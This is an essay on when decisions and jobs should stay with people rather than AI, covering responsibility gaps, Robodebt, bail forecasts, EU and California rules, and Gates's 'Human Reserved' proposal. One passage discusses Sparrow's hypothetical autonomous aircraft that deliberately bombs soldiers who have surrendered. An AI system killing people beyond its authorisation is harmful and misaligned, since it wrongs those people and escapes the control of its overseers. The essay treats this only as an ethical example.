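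There is no agreement on what an employer would owe a conscious AI system. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) proposes grouping consciousness indicators into five dimensions relevant to welfare and using them to determine which protections an AI system should have. It would also be hard to identify who was owed anything. Butlin and his co-authors point out that if a language model is conscious, each step of its processing might be conscious separately, or its experience might form one stream across a conversation. If the conscious subject existed only for a twenty-minute conversation, a weekly wage would be of little use to it.

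Feeling may not be necessary for such claims. Butlin and his co-authors mention that access consciousness or agency might be enough to give a being moral status. If either is, an AI system could be owed something for its work even if it failed to give the lonely client what he wanted.

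## Which decisions need a person who can answer for them?

Many people think a human should make, and answer for, decisions that seriously harm the people they go against. The usual examples are convicting and sentencing, dismissing an employee, refusing a benefit and killing in war. This objection to AI is one of principle, and it seems strongest where the person affected can't go elsewhere. A defendant, for example, can't choose another court the way a family refused by one bank can try another.

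One argument for requiring a person appeals to dignity. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a guide to the EU's rule on automated decisions, explains the rule as protection against becoming the "mere object" of a machine's decision. Another argument is that a criminal sentence expresses blame, which arguably requires a judge who can act for moral reasons. Two other arguments, about responsibility for harm and about reasons, are easier to examine because they identify something the affected person would lack if a machine decided.

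### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person deserves blame, because a machine made the decision. The term comes from Matthias's 2004 article *The responsibility gap*, which is about machines that learn. Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. With an ordinary machine, the instructions determine who had control. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle is normally responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

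A machine that keeps learning after its sale fits neither case. Matthias imagines an office tower lift that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. Nobody in the building told the lift to do that, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Better engineering would not remove the problem entirely, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Society can treat the loss as an accident and spread the cost through insurance or taxes, but then nobody answers for it.

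A loan agent built on a language model changes less than this lift, because its weights stay fixed after release. But its developer can't predict what it will do with every loan file, and any notes it keeps will alter its behaviour. The bank has more control over the agent than the lift's owner has over the lift, but less than a candle's owner has over the candle.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding them would cost too much. A pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers whom to charge instead:

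- The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army about this very risk, and a system that really makes its own choices will make some that they could neither predict nor control. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The commanding officer accepts the risk of stray shells when she orders artillery to fire. But shells don't choose targets, and the more the weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish her for its choices.
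- The machine could be responsible only if someone could punish it, which Sparrow thinks requires that it can suffer. Its suffering would have to be real enough that punishing it by mistake would do it a serious wrong. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. He thinks child soldiers pose a similar problem because they act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to bear the blame themselves.

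More accurate weapons would weaken this argument without defeating it. They would cause fewer wrongful deaths for which nobody can be blamed. But Sparrow thinks respect for an enemy includes having someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill him, even when the killing is lawful, so a weapon that never made a mistake would still fail to meet his requirement.

One reply is that the responsibility gap depends on an odd view of the machine, as independent enough to excuse the officer but not independent enough to be guilty. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's case is flawed and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. If the weapon is only a complicated tool, the people who built and deployed it made the decision, even if they couldn't foresee the details. A man who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground doesn't choose whom it bites, but we still blame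 him. This reply works well when someone took an unreasonable risk, but less well when everyone was careful. Those cases look rather like ordinary accidents, though, and we don't usually demand a culprit for accidents.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens accept that someone must be responsible and propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. A bank could likewise have a named director answer for all of its agents' lending. This would give the director a strong reason to test the agents properly, and customers would know whom to pursue. It would not show who had done wrong, if anyone had, because agreeing to take the punishment for a wrong doesn't make a person guilty of it, as when a man volunteers to serve his brother's prison sentence.

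### Who answers for a chatbot?

Compensation doesn't require a guilty individual, because the law can hold a firm liable, as it did in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt needed to fly after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page on the website stated that the reduction wasn't available after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

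The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada denied that it was liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that argument remarkable. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had been negligent, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

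The case shows that a customer can still have a remedy when software replaces an employee. A customer seeking a fare refund probably wants nothing more. But nobody had to explain why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. Someone who spent a year in prison because of a wrong decision may not consider a payment from the state an adequate answer.

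### Reasons from someone who can change the decision

The other main argument is that people harmed by a decision are owed reasons from someone they can challenge. Sparrow thinks the relatives of people killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. According to Matthias, being responsible includes being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked.

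AI could meet much of this demand. An AI benefits agent could explain a refusal in the claimant's own language at any hour, accept a missing document and reverse the decision immediately, which few benefit offices can match. Like an official's, its explanation might not describe what really produced the decision. If claimants only want mistakes explained and corrected, their objection is to how well AI performs, and a good enough agent would satisfy them.

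AI can't yet offer an explanation from somebody who has to stand by it. A lawyer can question an official, and her employer can discipline her. She may also have to look at the person she has harmed and admit she was wrong. Hardly anyone needs this for a parking fine, but someone facing prison might.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which recovered supposed overpayments of welfare between 2015 and 2019, shows what can happen when claimants can't reach anyone with the duty to check a decision and the power to change it. The system followed simple rules and used nothing like a language model. Benefits depended on what a claimant earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only the income employers had reported for the year. When the two sets of records didn't match, officers had previously investigated, often obtaining payslips or other evidence from employers. The scheme removed most of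 that work. Software spread the year's income evenly over the fortnights, and the claimant received a letter asking for an explanation. If the claimant didn't reply or couldn't find payslips that were several years old, the department could treat the average as proof of a debt.

The flaw is easy to see in an invented case. Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a year, loses her job, and then correctly reports no income while claiming benefits for the other 13. Averaging gives her A$500 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software concludes that she received A$200 too much in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits:

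13 × 0.5 × (A$500 − A$100) = A$2,600

An officer with her payslips would have seen within minutes that she owed nothing, but the department had gone from doing about 20,000 of these reviews a year to about 20,000 a week at the scheme's peak.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply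 with the law.

Robodebt is better evidence for checking individual cases than for the principle that a person must decide them. Software with accurate pay records for each fortnight would have avoided the false debts without any officers. There was also no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because anyone who understood the rule could predict exactly what it would do. People designed the scheme, approved it and defended it for years, so having people in charge did not prevent the harm. The commission recommended giving people a clear way to seek review of automated decisions and letting independent experts examine the rules behind them. A government could do both and still automate the decisions.

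### A bail decision has two parts

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2025) suggests another way to decide where people are needed, by separating decisions based on facts from decisions based on judgment. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, so a patient should want whichever doctor or machine is more accurate. The right immigration policy depends on what a society values, and Schneier expects people to keep making such decisions. For factual work, he thinks teams of people and AI will be best for a while, as they once were in chess, until the best AI surpasses them.

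A bail decision contains both kinds of question. A judge has to decide whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail for his trial. Part of this is a forecast of how likely he is to commit a crime if released. The other part is how much risk justifies locking up someone whom no court has convicted. If *p* is the probability of a crime, *H* the harm it would do and *D* the harm of detaining him, a judge who weighs only these things should detain him when

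p × H > D, or equivalently p > D / H

A judge who thinks a crime by a released defendant would be five times as bad as the detention will detain anyone with a risk above 20%. A judge who thinks it would be only twice as bad will detain only those above 50%. The first judge will therefore detain a defendant with a 30% risk and the second will release him, although both accept the same forecast. More data about him would not settle their disagreement.

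The two parts are harder to separate than this suggests. Someone has to choose whether the forecast counts arrests or convictions, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. If the forecast also covers missed hearings, someone has to choose whether a man who missed his bus counts the same as one who fled the country. These are value judgments, and they are easy to overlook once the result is a single number.

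Even where the line is clear, it doesn't follow that each case needs a judge. A legislature could debate the limit, set it at 20% and let software apply it to everyone. Schneier allows for something like this, where people work out the rules and machines apply them and send back the hard cases. So his distinction reserves the choice of values for people, but perhaps not the judge's job. Anyone who wants to keep the judge has to argue either that no rule covers defendants' circumstances well enough, which is a claim about performance, or that a defendant is owed a hearing before a person.

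In a comment on the essay, a reader named Keith Douglas asks whether the line means only that people are currently better at judgment. If it does, a system that gave better answers to ethical questions would move the line, as computers did in chess. But Schneier's reason seems to be that such questions have no single right answer. In that case, a machine's skill doesn't settle whether a society should let it choose, because that is a question about authority.

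### What human judges cost

The judges with different limits also illustrate a common reply, which is that people are inconsistent. Neither judge need ever state her limit, so the defendant can't challenge it and may not know that his freedom depended on which courtroom was free. Another of Schneier's readers remarks that people's answers depend on whether it is before or after lunch. (The best-known evidence for that, from Israeli parole hearings, is disputed, partly because the order of the cases was not random.)

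Better forecasts could bring large gains. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) simulated bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that following an algorithm's forecasts could have cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 42% without increasing crime. These are estimates because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But if the true gains are even half as large, leaving the decision to judges means accepting many unnecessary weeks in jail.

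Software can be biased too. An algorithm trained on the records of prejudiced policing may repeat the prejudice in every courtroom that uses it. But researchers can check for this by running the algorithm on thousands of past cases, which would be impractical with a judge. One compromise is to give judges the forecast as advice, but this may capture little of the gain if they override good advice as often as people in other experiments do.

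### The overseer who takes the blame

A person kept in the process can also be blamed for an outcome they did not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

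Suppose a bank has one officer sign 240 of its AI agent's loan refusals in an eight-hour day, which gives her two minutes for each. A regulator later discovers that the agent has been refusing people from one part of town, a pattern the officer could not have found by reading one file at a time. Because she signed every refusal, the bank can say that a trained officer reviewed them all, and the customers have someone to blame. But she can't explain the decisions, and punishing her would be as unfair as punishing the commanding officer in Sparrow's argument.

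Sparrow saw the same difficulty in the case of a fighter pilot who has the final say on whether to fire but relies on a computer to tell friend from enemy. If the computer is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame. He also doubted that human approval would last in war, because battles are becoming too fast for it and a weapon that has to wait for permission will lose to one that doesn't. Banks and benefit offices face milder pressure for speed, since a reviewer who takes an hour costs 30 times as much per file as one who takes two minutes.

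A reviewer who signs off on a decision can therefore fairly be held answerable for it only if she has the evidence, enough time to read it, and the power to refuse without damaging her career. Even then she may make the decisions less accurate, as the earlier calculation about reviewing shows, so the case for keeping her would have to be that someone can answer for them.

### What the law requires the person to do

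In late 2026, three of the main rules on this subject gave people quite different jobs.

| Rule | Decisions it covers | What the person has to do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Step in when the affected person asks, hear their side and reconsider | Already in force |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | "High-risk" uses, including many in credit, hiring, benefits and courts | Monitor the system, understand its limits, and override or stop it when necessary | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
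| SB 947 (California) | Firing or disciplining an employee mainly on a system's output | Corroborate the decision with evidence | July 2027 |

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, comes closest to a right to a human decision. GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it seriously affects them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. For these cases, Compliance Kit's *Automated decision-making (Article 22)* lists three safeguards: human intervention, the right to be heard and the right to contest the decision. A bank that relies on the contract exception can let software refuse a loan as long as an applicant who objects can get a person to review the refusal,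 though most applicants won't ask.

The future of Article 22 is uncertain. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the European Commission wanted to stop treating it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft among the member states dropped that change. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, but The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* notes that they still have to negotiate the final law with the European Parliament. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Britain has already replaced Article 22 with four new articles. The British rules depend on whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, anyone judging this must consider how far the decision came from profiling, so signing off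 a decision without reading it should not be enough.

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and it mentions the danger of relying too much on a system's output. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision, but for some uses of biometric identification two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus* describes the Commission's proposal to postpone them by 16 months, and the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Act does not cover military systems, so it does not apply to Sparrow's aircraft.

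California's No Robo Bosses Act became law on 30 September 2026. The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system when they fire or discipline someone. If they rely on it primarily, a person has to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if that person can't corroborate the decision or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. Once someone has shown that a system played a part, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules. The penalty is $500 per violation. The governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, would also have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions.

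How well human review protects an employee depends largely on what counts as corroboration. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reads timecards and reports an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer who opens the employee's personnel file finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the report. But the law also lets the reviewer corroborate a decision with the same data the system used. A reviewer who only rereads the timecards will find that the absences are real and may approve the dismissal.

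The dismissed employee must also receive a written notice with contact details for a person who can tell her more about the decision. The law doesn't require that person to be the one who reviewed the decision, so she may never speak to anyone who can answer for her dismissal.

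## Should some jobs be reserved for people even if AI does them as well?

California's firing law requires a person to corroborate some dismissals, but a company can still hand much of a manager's other work to AI. A stronger rule would keep AI out of a role entirely, even if it did the work as well as a person. In one large survey, Americans had clear moral objections to automating about one in eight occupations. Such a rule has few drawbacks when it covers a single conversation, such as telling a patient that she is dying, but when it covers a whole occupation, people who can't afford human help may get no help.

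### What Americans would keep for people

In the survey by Friis and Riley, support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58% when respondents imagined AI that did the work better and more cheaply. Those percentages depend on the counting method, which *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes. Each respondent rated ten of the 940 occupations, which produced 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. An occupation counted as supported if most of the people who rated it favoured automating its core tasks, so one person's answer could decide a close case. The published margin of error, about three percentage points either way, reflects the number of occupations, not the small number of people who rated each one. The overall shares are probably about right, but the survey is weak evidence about any single occupation whose raters were closely split.

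Friis and Riley measured moral objections separately. Respondents rated seven statements about an occupation, including one that they would feel betrayed to find AI in it, and the researchers averaged the answers into a repugnance score from 1 to 7. They classed an occupation as off limits if its average was clearly above 4, the neutral midpoint. About 12% of occupations qualified, or some 113 of the 940. The blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists scores from both ends of the scale, including these:

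| Job | Average score, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| File clerks | 2.17 |
| Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Administrative judges and hearing officers | 5.62 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 |
| Clergy | 5.91 |

People probably have different reasons for the high scores. They may want a judge who can answer for her decision and a therapist who cares about them. A machine that outran every sprinter would defeat the purpose of a race, which is to see how fast people can run. The score combines these reasons, although some may be much better than others.

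Most raters would not automate 42% of occupations even with superior AI. This includes roughly 30% of all occupations, for which raters oppose automation but have no clear moral objection to it. Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) lists nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers among the occupations people would be unwilling to automate even if the technology improved. For reactor operators, at least, this may be because people still doubt AI's reliability. Very few respondents wanted to keep AI out of work entirely. To assist people, 94% favoured using today's AI and nearly 96% a more advanced version.

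A law reserving jobs for people would matter soonest in what Friis and Riley call "moral friction zones", where AI can do the work but people object to its doing so. The Harvard Business School AI Institute gives school psychologists and fraud examiners as examples. The public would accept the automation of cashiers and conveyor operators, but AI can't yet do those jobs.

The question may also be better asked about tasks than about whole occupations. Downes and her colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to AI and why, and found that they would hand over some parts of their work but not others. One academic would let AI pick out the key points for a lecture but not write the whole lecture, because then it wouldn't be her contribution. Someone who opposes replacing therapists with AI might likewise not object to AI that books appointments and writes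 up notes.

### Refusing, paying and forbidding

The survey could overstate or understate opposition to automation. Respondents give up nothing by refusing a robot in a survey, but it is also easy for them to accept one that threatens somebody else's job, and Friis and Riley did not ask people about automating their own occupations. Riley suspects that respondents will be less comfortable once automation actually happens and they have more at stake.

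Some objectors do act on their views. According to a summary of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, people whose moral opposition to AI was one standard deviation stronger used AI 42% less, and the opposition preceded the behaviour by up to 573 days. This is a correlation, and avoiding a chatbot is a much smaller sacrifice than paying for a nanny. Where money was at stake, many of Upwork's former clients apparently gave up human writers and translators without much regret, but few people consider writing product descriptions sacred.

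A better test would offer parents a choice between a human carer and an equally good AI service at half the price, and record how many chose the human. Even that result would be hard to interpret, because a parent on a low wage might badly want a human carer but be unable to pay for one.

Sincerely refusing something for yourself doesn't justify a ban, either. A ban on robot childcare would restrict only the parents willing to use it. Some respondents do seem to want a ban for everyone, since one statement on the repugnance scale is that the job should stay off limits to machines however advanced AI becomes. But a person can agree with that statement without considering who would then go without care.

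Demand will keep people in some jobs without a law requiring it. Computers have played chess better than any person for decades, and people still follow human tournaments. Riley makes a similar point about products whose buyers care as much about how they were made as about the price. These markets need honest labelling at most, because the experiments on empathy suggest that people often can't tell human sympathy from AI's.

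Customer choice protects a role less well when someone else chooses for the customer. A care home might buy robots to save money, and a resident with dementia can't switch to another home. Choice also fails when a human service loses too many customers to stay open. Suppose a clinic with human doctors needs 1,000 patients to cover its costs, and 400 of its 1,200 patients leave for a cheaper AI clinic. It closes, and the other 800 lose doctors they were willing to pay for. In cases like these, a law could give people something they want but can't buy individually.

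### Gates's nature reserves

Competition between employers is another reason for a law. In *L’era turbolenta dell’AI è arrivata. Le scelte che facciamo ora sono fondamentali*, the Italian version of his August essay, Gates (2026) writes that once one company uses AI and robots to cut its prices, its competitors face enormous pressure to do the same. Start-ups will do it even if established companies hold back. An employer that wants to keep its staff may therefore be able to do so only if the law requires every employer to keep theirs.

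Gates chose the name Human Reserved because it reminds him of nature reserves, where people could build roads and houses but choose not to because they would lose too much. The analogy explains why someone might turn down a profitable use. But unlike land, which can be left alone, a reserved job needs someone willing to do it at a wage others can afford.

Gates has two kinds of reason for reserving some jobs for people. The first is economic. Automating a role may displace many people who can't easily change jobs, and he doesn't think anyone can tell a 55-year-old construction worker to work in a care home and expect him to find it fulfilling. The second covers tasks that he sees no technical reason a robot couldn't do but believes it shouldn't, such as telling a patient that she has an incurable disease.

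Gates doesn't say exactly why it shouldn't, but his account of his father, who died of Alzheimer's disease in 2020, suggests an answer. Paid carers looked after his father day and night, and they knew when he was hungry even when he couldn't tell them. Gates writes that no robot could or should have given that care. These are separate claims. A robot that learned to recognise hunger would disprove the first, and the second would then need its own argument, perhaps about what people owe a helpless person.

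The two reasons lead to different rules. In an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates described permanent reservations and temporary ones that protect workers who can't realistically start again, such as factory workers late in their careers. He said people are clearly better suited to childcare and jury service. He would not ban AI from education or health care, where a person would stay in charge and use it to do more. That would be augmentation, and it would not settle how many people each school or hospital still employed.

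Gates has also tried to estimate what share of jobs a society could plausibly reserve. He told Axios that "in a very extreme form" it might be 40% at first, and that he couldn't get any higher. This is his rough upper limit, not a target. It is well above the survey's 12%, but that figure is a share of occupations, so an occupation with a few thousand workers counts as much as one with millions.

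Reserving even 40% of jobs for people would leave the other 60% unprotected. If machines took all the others, sharing the reserved work equally would cut a 40-hour week to 16 hours, and many people would have to change occupations, such as accountants retraining as nursery staff. Gates presents reserving jobs as only part of the solution. He also wants new national and international institutions, a stronger safety net, and taxes on robots and AI.

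His essay leaves several questions open, including who would decide what to reserve, by what criteria, and how to stop companies from cheating. He expects countries to answer differently. Some may insist on human carers for old people, while Japan might welcome robots because its workforce is shrinking and it has too few young people to look after its elderly.

### Etzioni and the missing carers

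The computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied to Gates in GeekWire. He agrees about the danger to jobs, especially for young people, and calls Human Reserved both Gates's best idea and his most privileged one. He accepts that a person should deliver the news of an incurable disease. But he rejects the economic argument that jobs should be reserved when workers have nowhere else to go. He says this protects the jobs only for a while and makes the service more expensive in the meantime.

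Etzioni's main objection is that there may be nobody available to do a reserved job. Home health and personal care aides in the United States earn a median of $34,900 a year, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 765,000 openings a year through 2034. About a third of home care aides are immigrants, so tighter immigration enforcement could reduce the number of aides. When there aren't enough carers, a rule that only people may provide care means in practice that it goes to the families who can pay the most.

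The Bureau's figure of 765,000 is a projection of openings, not a count of unfilled posts. It includes openings that appear when workers leave the occupation, so it partly measures how quickly aides quit. Better pay, which Etzioni himself supports, would probably keep more of them, but someone would have to fund it. Round-the-clock care fills 168 hours a week, which takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. At the median wage, their pay alone would total about $147,000 a year.

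Suppose 100 families in a town each need a full-time carer, and only 80 carers are available. The price rises until 20 families, most of them poorer, drop out. If robot carers are legal, those 20 can at least have a robot. Some of the other 80 may choose one too, which lowers the price for families who want a person. If robot carers are illegal, the 20 get nothing. Carers earn more under the ban, and the higher wages may attract a few more of them over time, but this comes at the expense of the families who go without.

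Etzioni would instead fund enough aides to cover the hours that need a person, and use machines for the rest. His example is Jan Worrell, who is 85 and lives alone in Washington State with an AI companion called ElliQ. It interacts with her about eight times a day and encourages her to drink water and keep moving. Etzioni is on ElliQ's board, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But Gates concedes part of it, since he thinks AI might be the only outside contact some isolated old people have, and that this would be better than nothing.

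Etzioni's plan also has a weakness, because an insurer that has paid for the machine may decide that very few hours of care need a person. Preventing this would require guaranteeing a minimum amount of human care. Like a ban on robots, that guarantee would reserve some work for people, but it would also oblige someone to supply a carer, instead of only removing the alternative.

Cost also explains why it is easier to agree that a doctor should tell a patient about an incurable disease. The conversation takes perhaps half an hour, and the hospital already employs the doctor. No ban is needed, because a rule could require the hospital to offer every patient this conversation, and patients who would rather read the result alone at home could decline.

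### When slowing automation down makes sense

Etzioni dismisses the economic reason too quickly, because replacing a worker can be profitable for a firm and wasteful overall. Suppose a factory pays a man $50,000 a year, and the best job he could get elsewhere would pay $25,000, which is also the value of what he would produce there. The factory gains from any machine that costs less than $50,000 a year. But total output rises only if the machine costs less than $25,000, because the man's work elsewhere is what society gets in return for the machine. With *w* for his wage, *a* for the value of his work in the alternative job and *m* for the yearly cost of the machine, automation is profitable but wasteful when

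a < m < w

Two machines that do the job equally well can therefore call for different policies.

| | Machine costs $40,000 a year | Machine costs $20,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm gains by replacing him | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| What he loses | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Combined result | −$15,000 | +$5,000 |

A delay is worthwhile in the first case. In the second, the firm's gain is large enough to compensate him in full with $5,000 left over, so a government would do better to allow the machine, tax part of the gain and use it to make up his lost pay. Etzioni suggests something similar, topping up the wages of people who move to worse-paid jobs. Gates would object that employment is also a source of dignity and social connection. If the man values those at more than $5,000 a year, keeping him is again the better choice.

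The case for delay usually weakens with time, because machines get cheaper and workers can retrain. A 25-year-old might learn a new trade in two years, but a 55-year-old might need the delay to last until he retires. This supports Gates's temporary protection for older workers, but it gives his employer no reason to hire another person when he leaves.

These sums also hold only if protection doesn't change whom firms hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people have lost ground mainly because firms hire fewer of them, and Etzioni describes the damage as jobs that never get posted. A rule that protects existing workers doesn't help a graduate whom no firm has hired. It may harm her, since a firm that can't later replace its staff with AI has a reason to hire fewer people now.

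Keeping a job for people may not preserve what they valued about it. In *Replaceable but Employed*, Gans (2026) uses an economic model of the meaning of work and finds that automation can reduce the value of work before it eliminates any jobs. Employers then have to pay more to compensate, or workers bear part of the loss if wages adjust only partly. In the model, a developer may profit by demonstrating a machine in public, because the demonstration lowers the value of the human alternative. A builder who keeps his job while a better robot stands idle might therefore keep his wages but lose some of the dignity that Gates wants to protect. A priest probably wouldn't feel the same loss if a machine could recite the words.

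### Taxing the machines instead

A tax slows automation without forbidding it. Gates complains that American employers pay payroll tax on wages but can usually deduct the full cost of a robot at once. Employers can deduct wages too, so the main difference is the payroll tax. For most workers, the employer's share of the main federal payroll taxes is 7.65% of wages, or $1.53 an hour for someone who earns $20 an hour.

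That tax is too small to save many jobs. In an example from Gates's essay, a worker on $20 an hour loses the job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. A tax of $1.53 an hour on the robot would raise some revenue, but the firm would still replace the worker unless the tax exceeded $10. A modest tax would mostly save jobs where the machine is only slightly cheaper than the person. These are cases of so-so automation, where society gives up least by waiting.

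Etzioni would accept the robot tax at once but not Gates's tax on AI tokens. Tokens measure how much text a model processes, which has little to do with how many people it replaces. A class learning calculus with an AI tutor uses them continuously, while a model that replaces a 40-person call centre may use relatively few. Companies could also avoid the tax by running models on their own computers or on servers abroad, and taxing American models would make Chinese ones look cheaper. Etzioni adds that the price of a given level of performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents in October 2024. That point is weaker, because revenue could still grow if people used far more tokens.

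Gates first proposed a robot tax years ago. Bessen and Cianciolo (2017) objected at the time that automation was creating more jobs than it destroyed, so a tax would slow job creation. Gates thinks history is a poor guide this time because the new jobs Americans took when they moved from farms to offices required human thinking, which AI can now replace. Employment figures don't yet show who is right.

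Foreign competition limits both taxes and job reservations. Care workers have to be where their patients are, so a country can reserve care work without worrying much about imports. Factory workers are harder to protect, although Gates used them as his example of people who need temporary help. Suppose foreign robots make a chair for $100, and keeping people in a domestic factory raises its price to $115. Most customers will buy the import, and the reserved jobs will disappear when the factory closes. A tariff on robot-made goods could offset the price difference, but customs officers can't tell whether a robot made a chair by looking at it. A wage subsidy would keep the domestic price down and pass the cost to taxpayers.

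Gates answers the general complaint about inefficiency by saying that AI will speed up innovation enough for a society to tolerate a little waste. This may well be true of society as a whole, but it is less reassuring for a family that needs care and hasn't shared in the gains. His proposal therefore depends heavily on the taxes and safety net that come with it.

### Laws that already reserve work

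The law already reserves some roles for people, such as jury service. Jurors judge the defendant as fellow citizens, and nobody's livelihood depends on the role, so it is reserved mostly on principle.

Licensing laws keep software out of many professions for a different reason. A state restricts medicine to licensed doctors mainly to protect patients from incompetence. If AI became more competent than the doctors, admitting it would serve the law's purpose. These laws are therefore poor evidence that a society objects to AI doctors on principle, even though they may in practice reserve the work for people for some time.

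In 2025, Illinois passed a law reserving therapy for human therapists. This fits public opinion, since therapists have one of the highest repugnance scores, but it raises the same problem as human-only care. Gates writes that most communities have too few counsellors, psychiatrists and addiction specialists. People in Illinois who can't get therapy from AI might find a human therapist, go without, or describe their troubles to a general-purpose chatbot. If most of them go without or use a chatbot, the law will have protected therapists more than their clients.

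Researchers could learn which of these happens by comparing waiting times, the use of general chatbots and how many clients recover in Illinois and in similar states that have no such law. The act is too recent for this comparison to show lasting effects. A drop in the number of AI therapy products on sale would show only that companies had obeyed the act.

According to Gates, China limits AI companion apps, forbids designs that encourage emotional dependence, and bans virtual relatives and romantic partners for minors. These rules restrict a kind of relationship rather than an occupation, and they are meant to protect the children who would use the apps, whether or not any worker has lost a job. But they can't give those children human friends, just as a ban on care robots can't provide carers.

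Bans on self-service gasoline show how reserving a job for people can outlast its original purpose. New Jersey banned self-service in 1949 over concerns that customers would be more likely than attendants to start fires. It kept the ban for decades after drivers in other states were routinely filling their own tanks, even though their experience had weakened the safety objection. Oregon had a similar ban and did not allow self-service statewide until 2023. Such bans keep attendants in work, and some drivers like staying in their cars. But a government that wants to protect workers only temporarily should probably write the end date into the law, because the people who benefit will resist setting one later.

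Companies may also keep a reserved job in name only. A care home could employ one licensed carer to supervise 50 robots and claim that a person provides all the care. A law that reserves only the job title would allow this, so the law has to specify what the person must do. Such a law is harder to write, and compliance is harder to check, especially when the important part of the work is sitting with someone.

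Public sympathy may not go to the workers who most need protection. Friis and Riley found that occupations facing resistance to AI tend to pay better and to employ a disproportionate share of White and female workers. They warn that this resistance could deepen economic and racial inequality while partly reducing inequality between men and women. A 55-year-old file clerk may find it as hard to start again as the construction worker in Gates's example, but file clerks had the lowest repugnance score listed above.

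## How can one decide whether a person should stay in a given role?

Public sympathy is a poor guide to which roles people should keep. Researchers at the Spanish bank Santander have published a method that reduces the decision to a few scores. It is explicit enough for outsiders to check, but the AI system's accuracy barely affects the result. Surveys measure how much human involvement workers want, but not whether it helps. Employers and governments would probably do better to work through a short series of questions and weigh the answers against each other.

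### Santander's five gates

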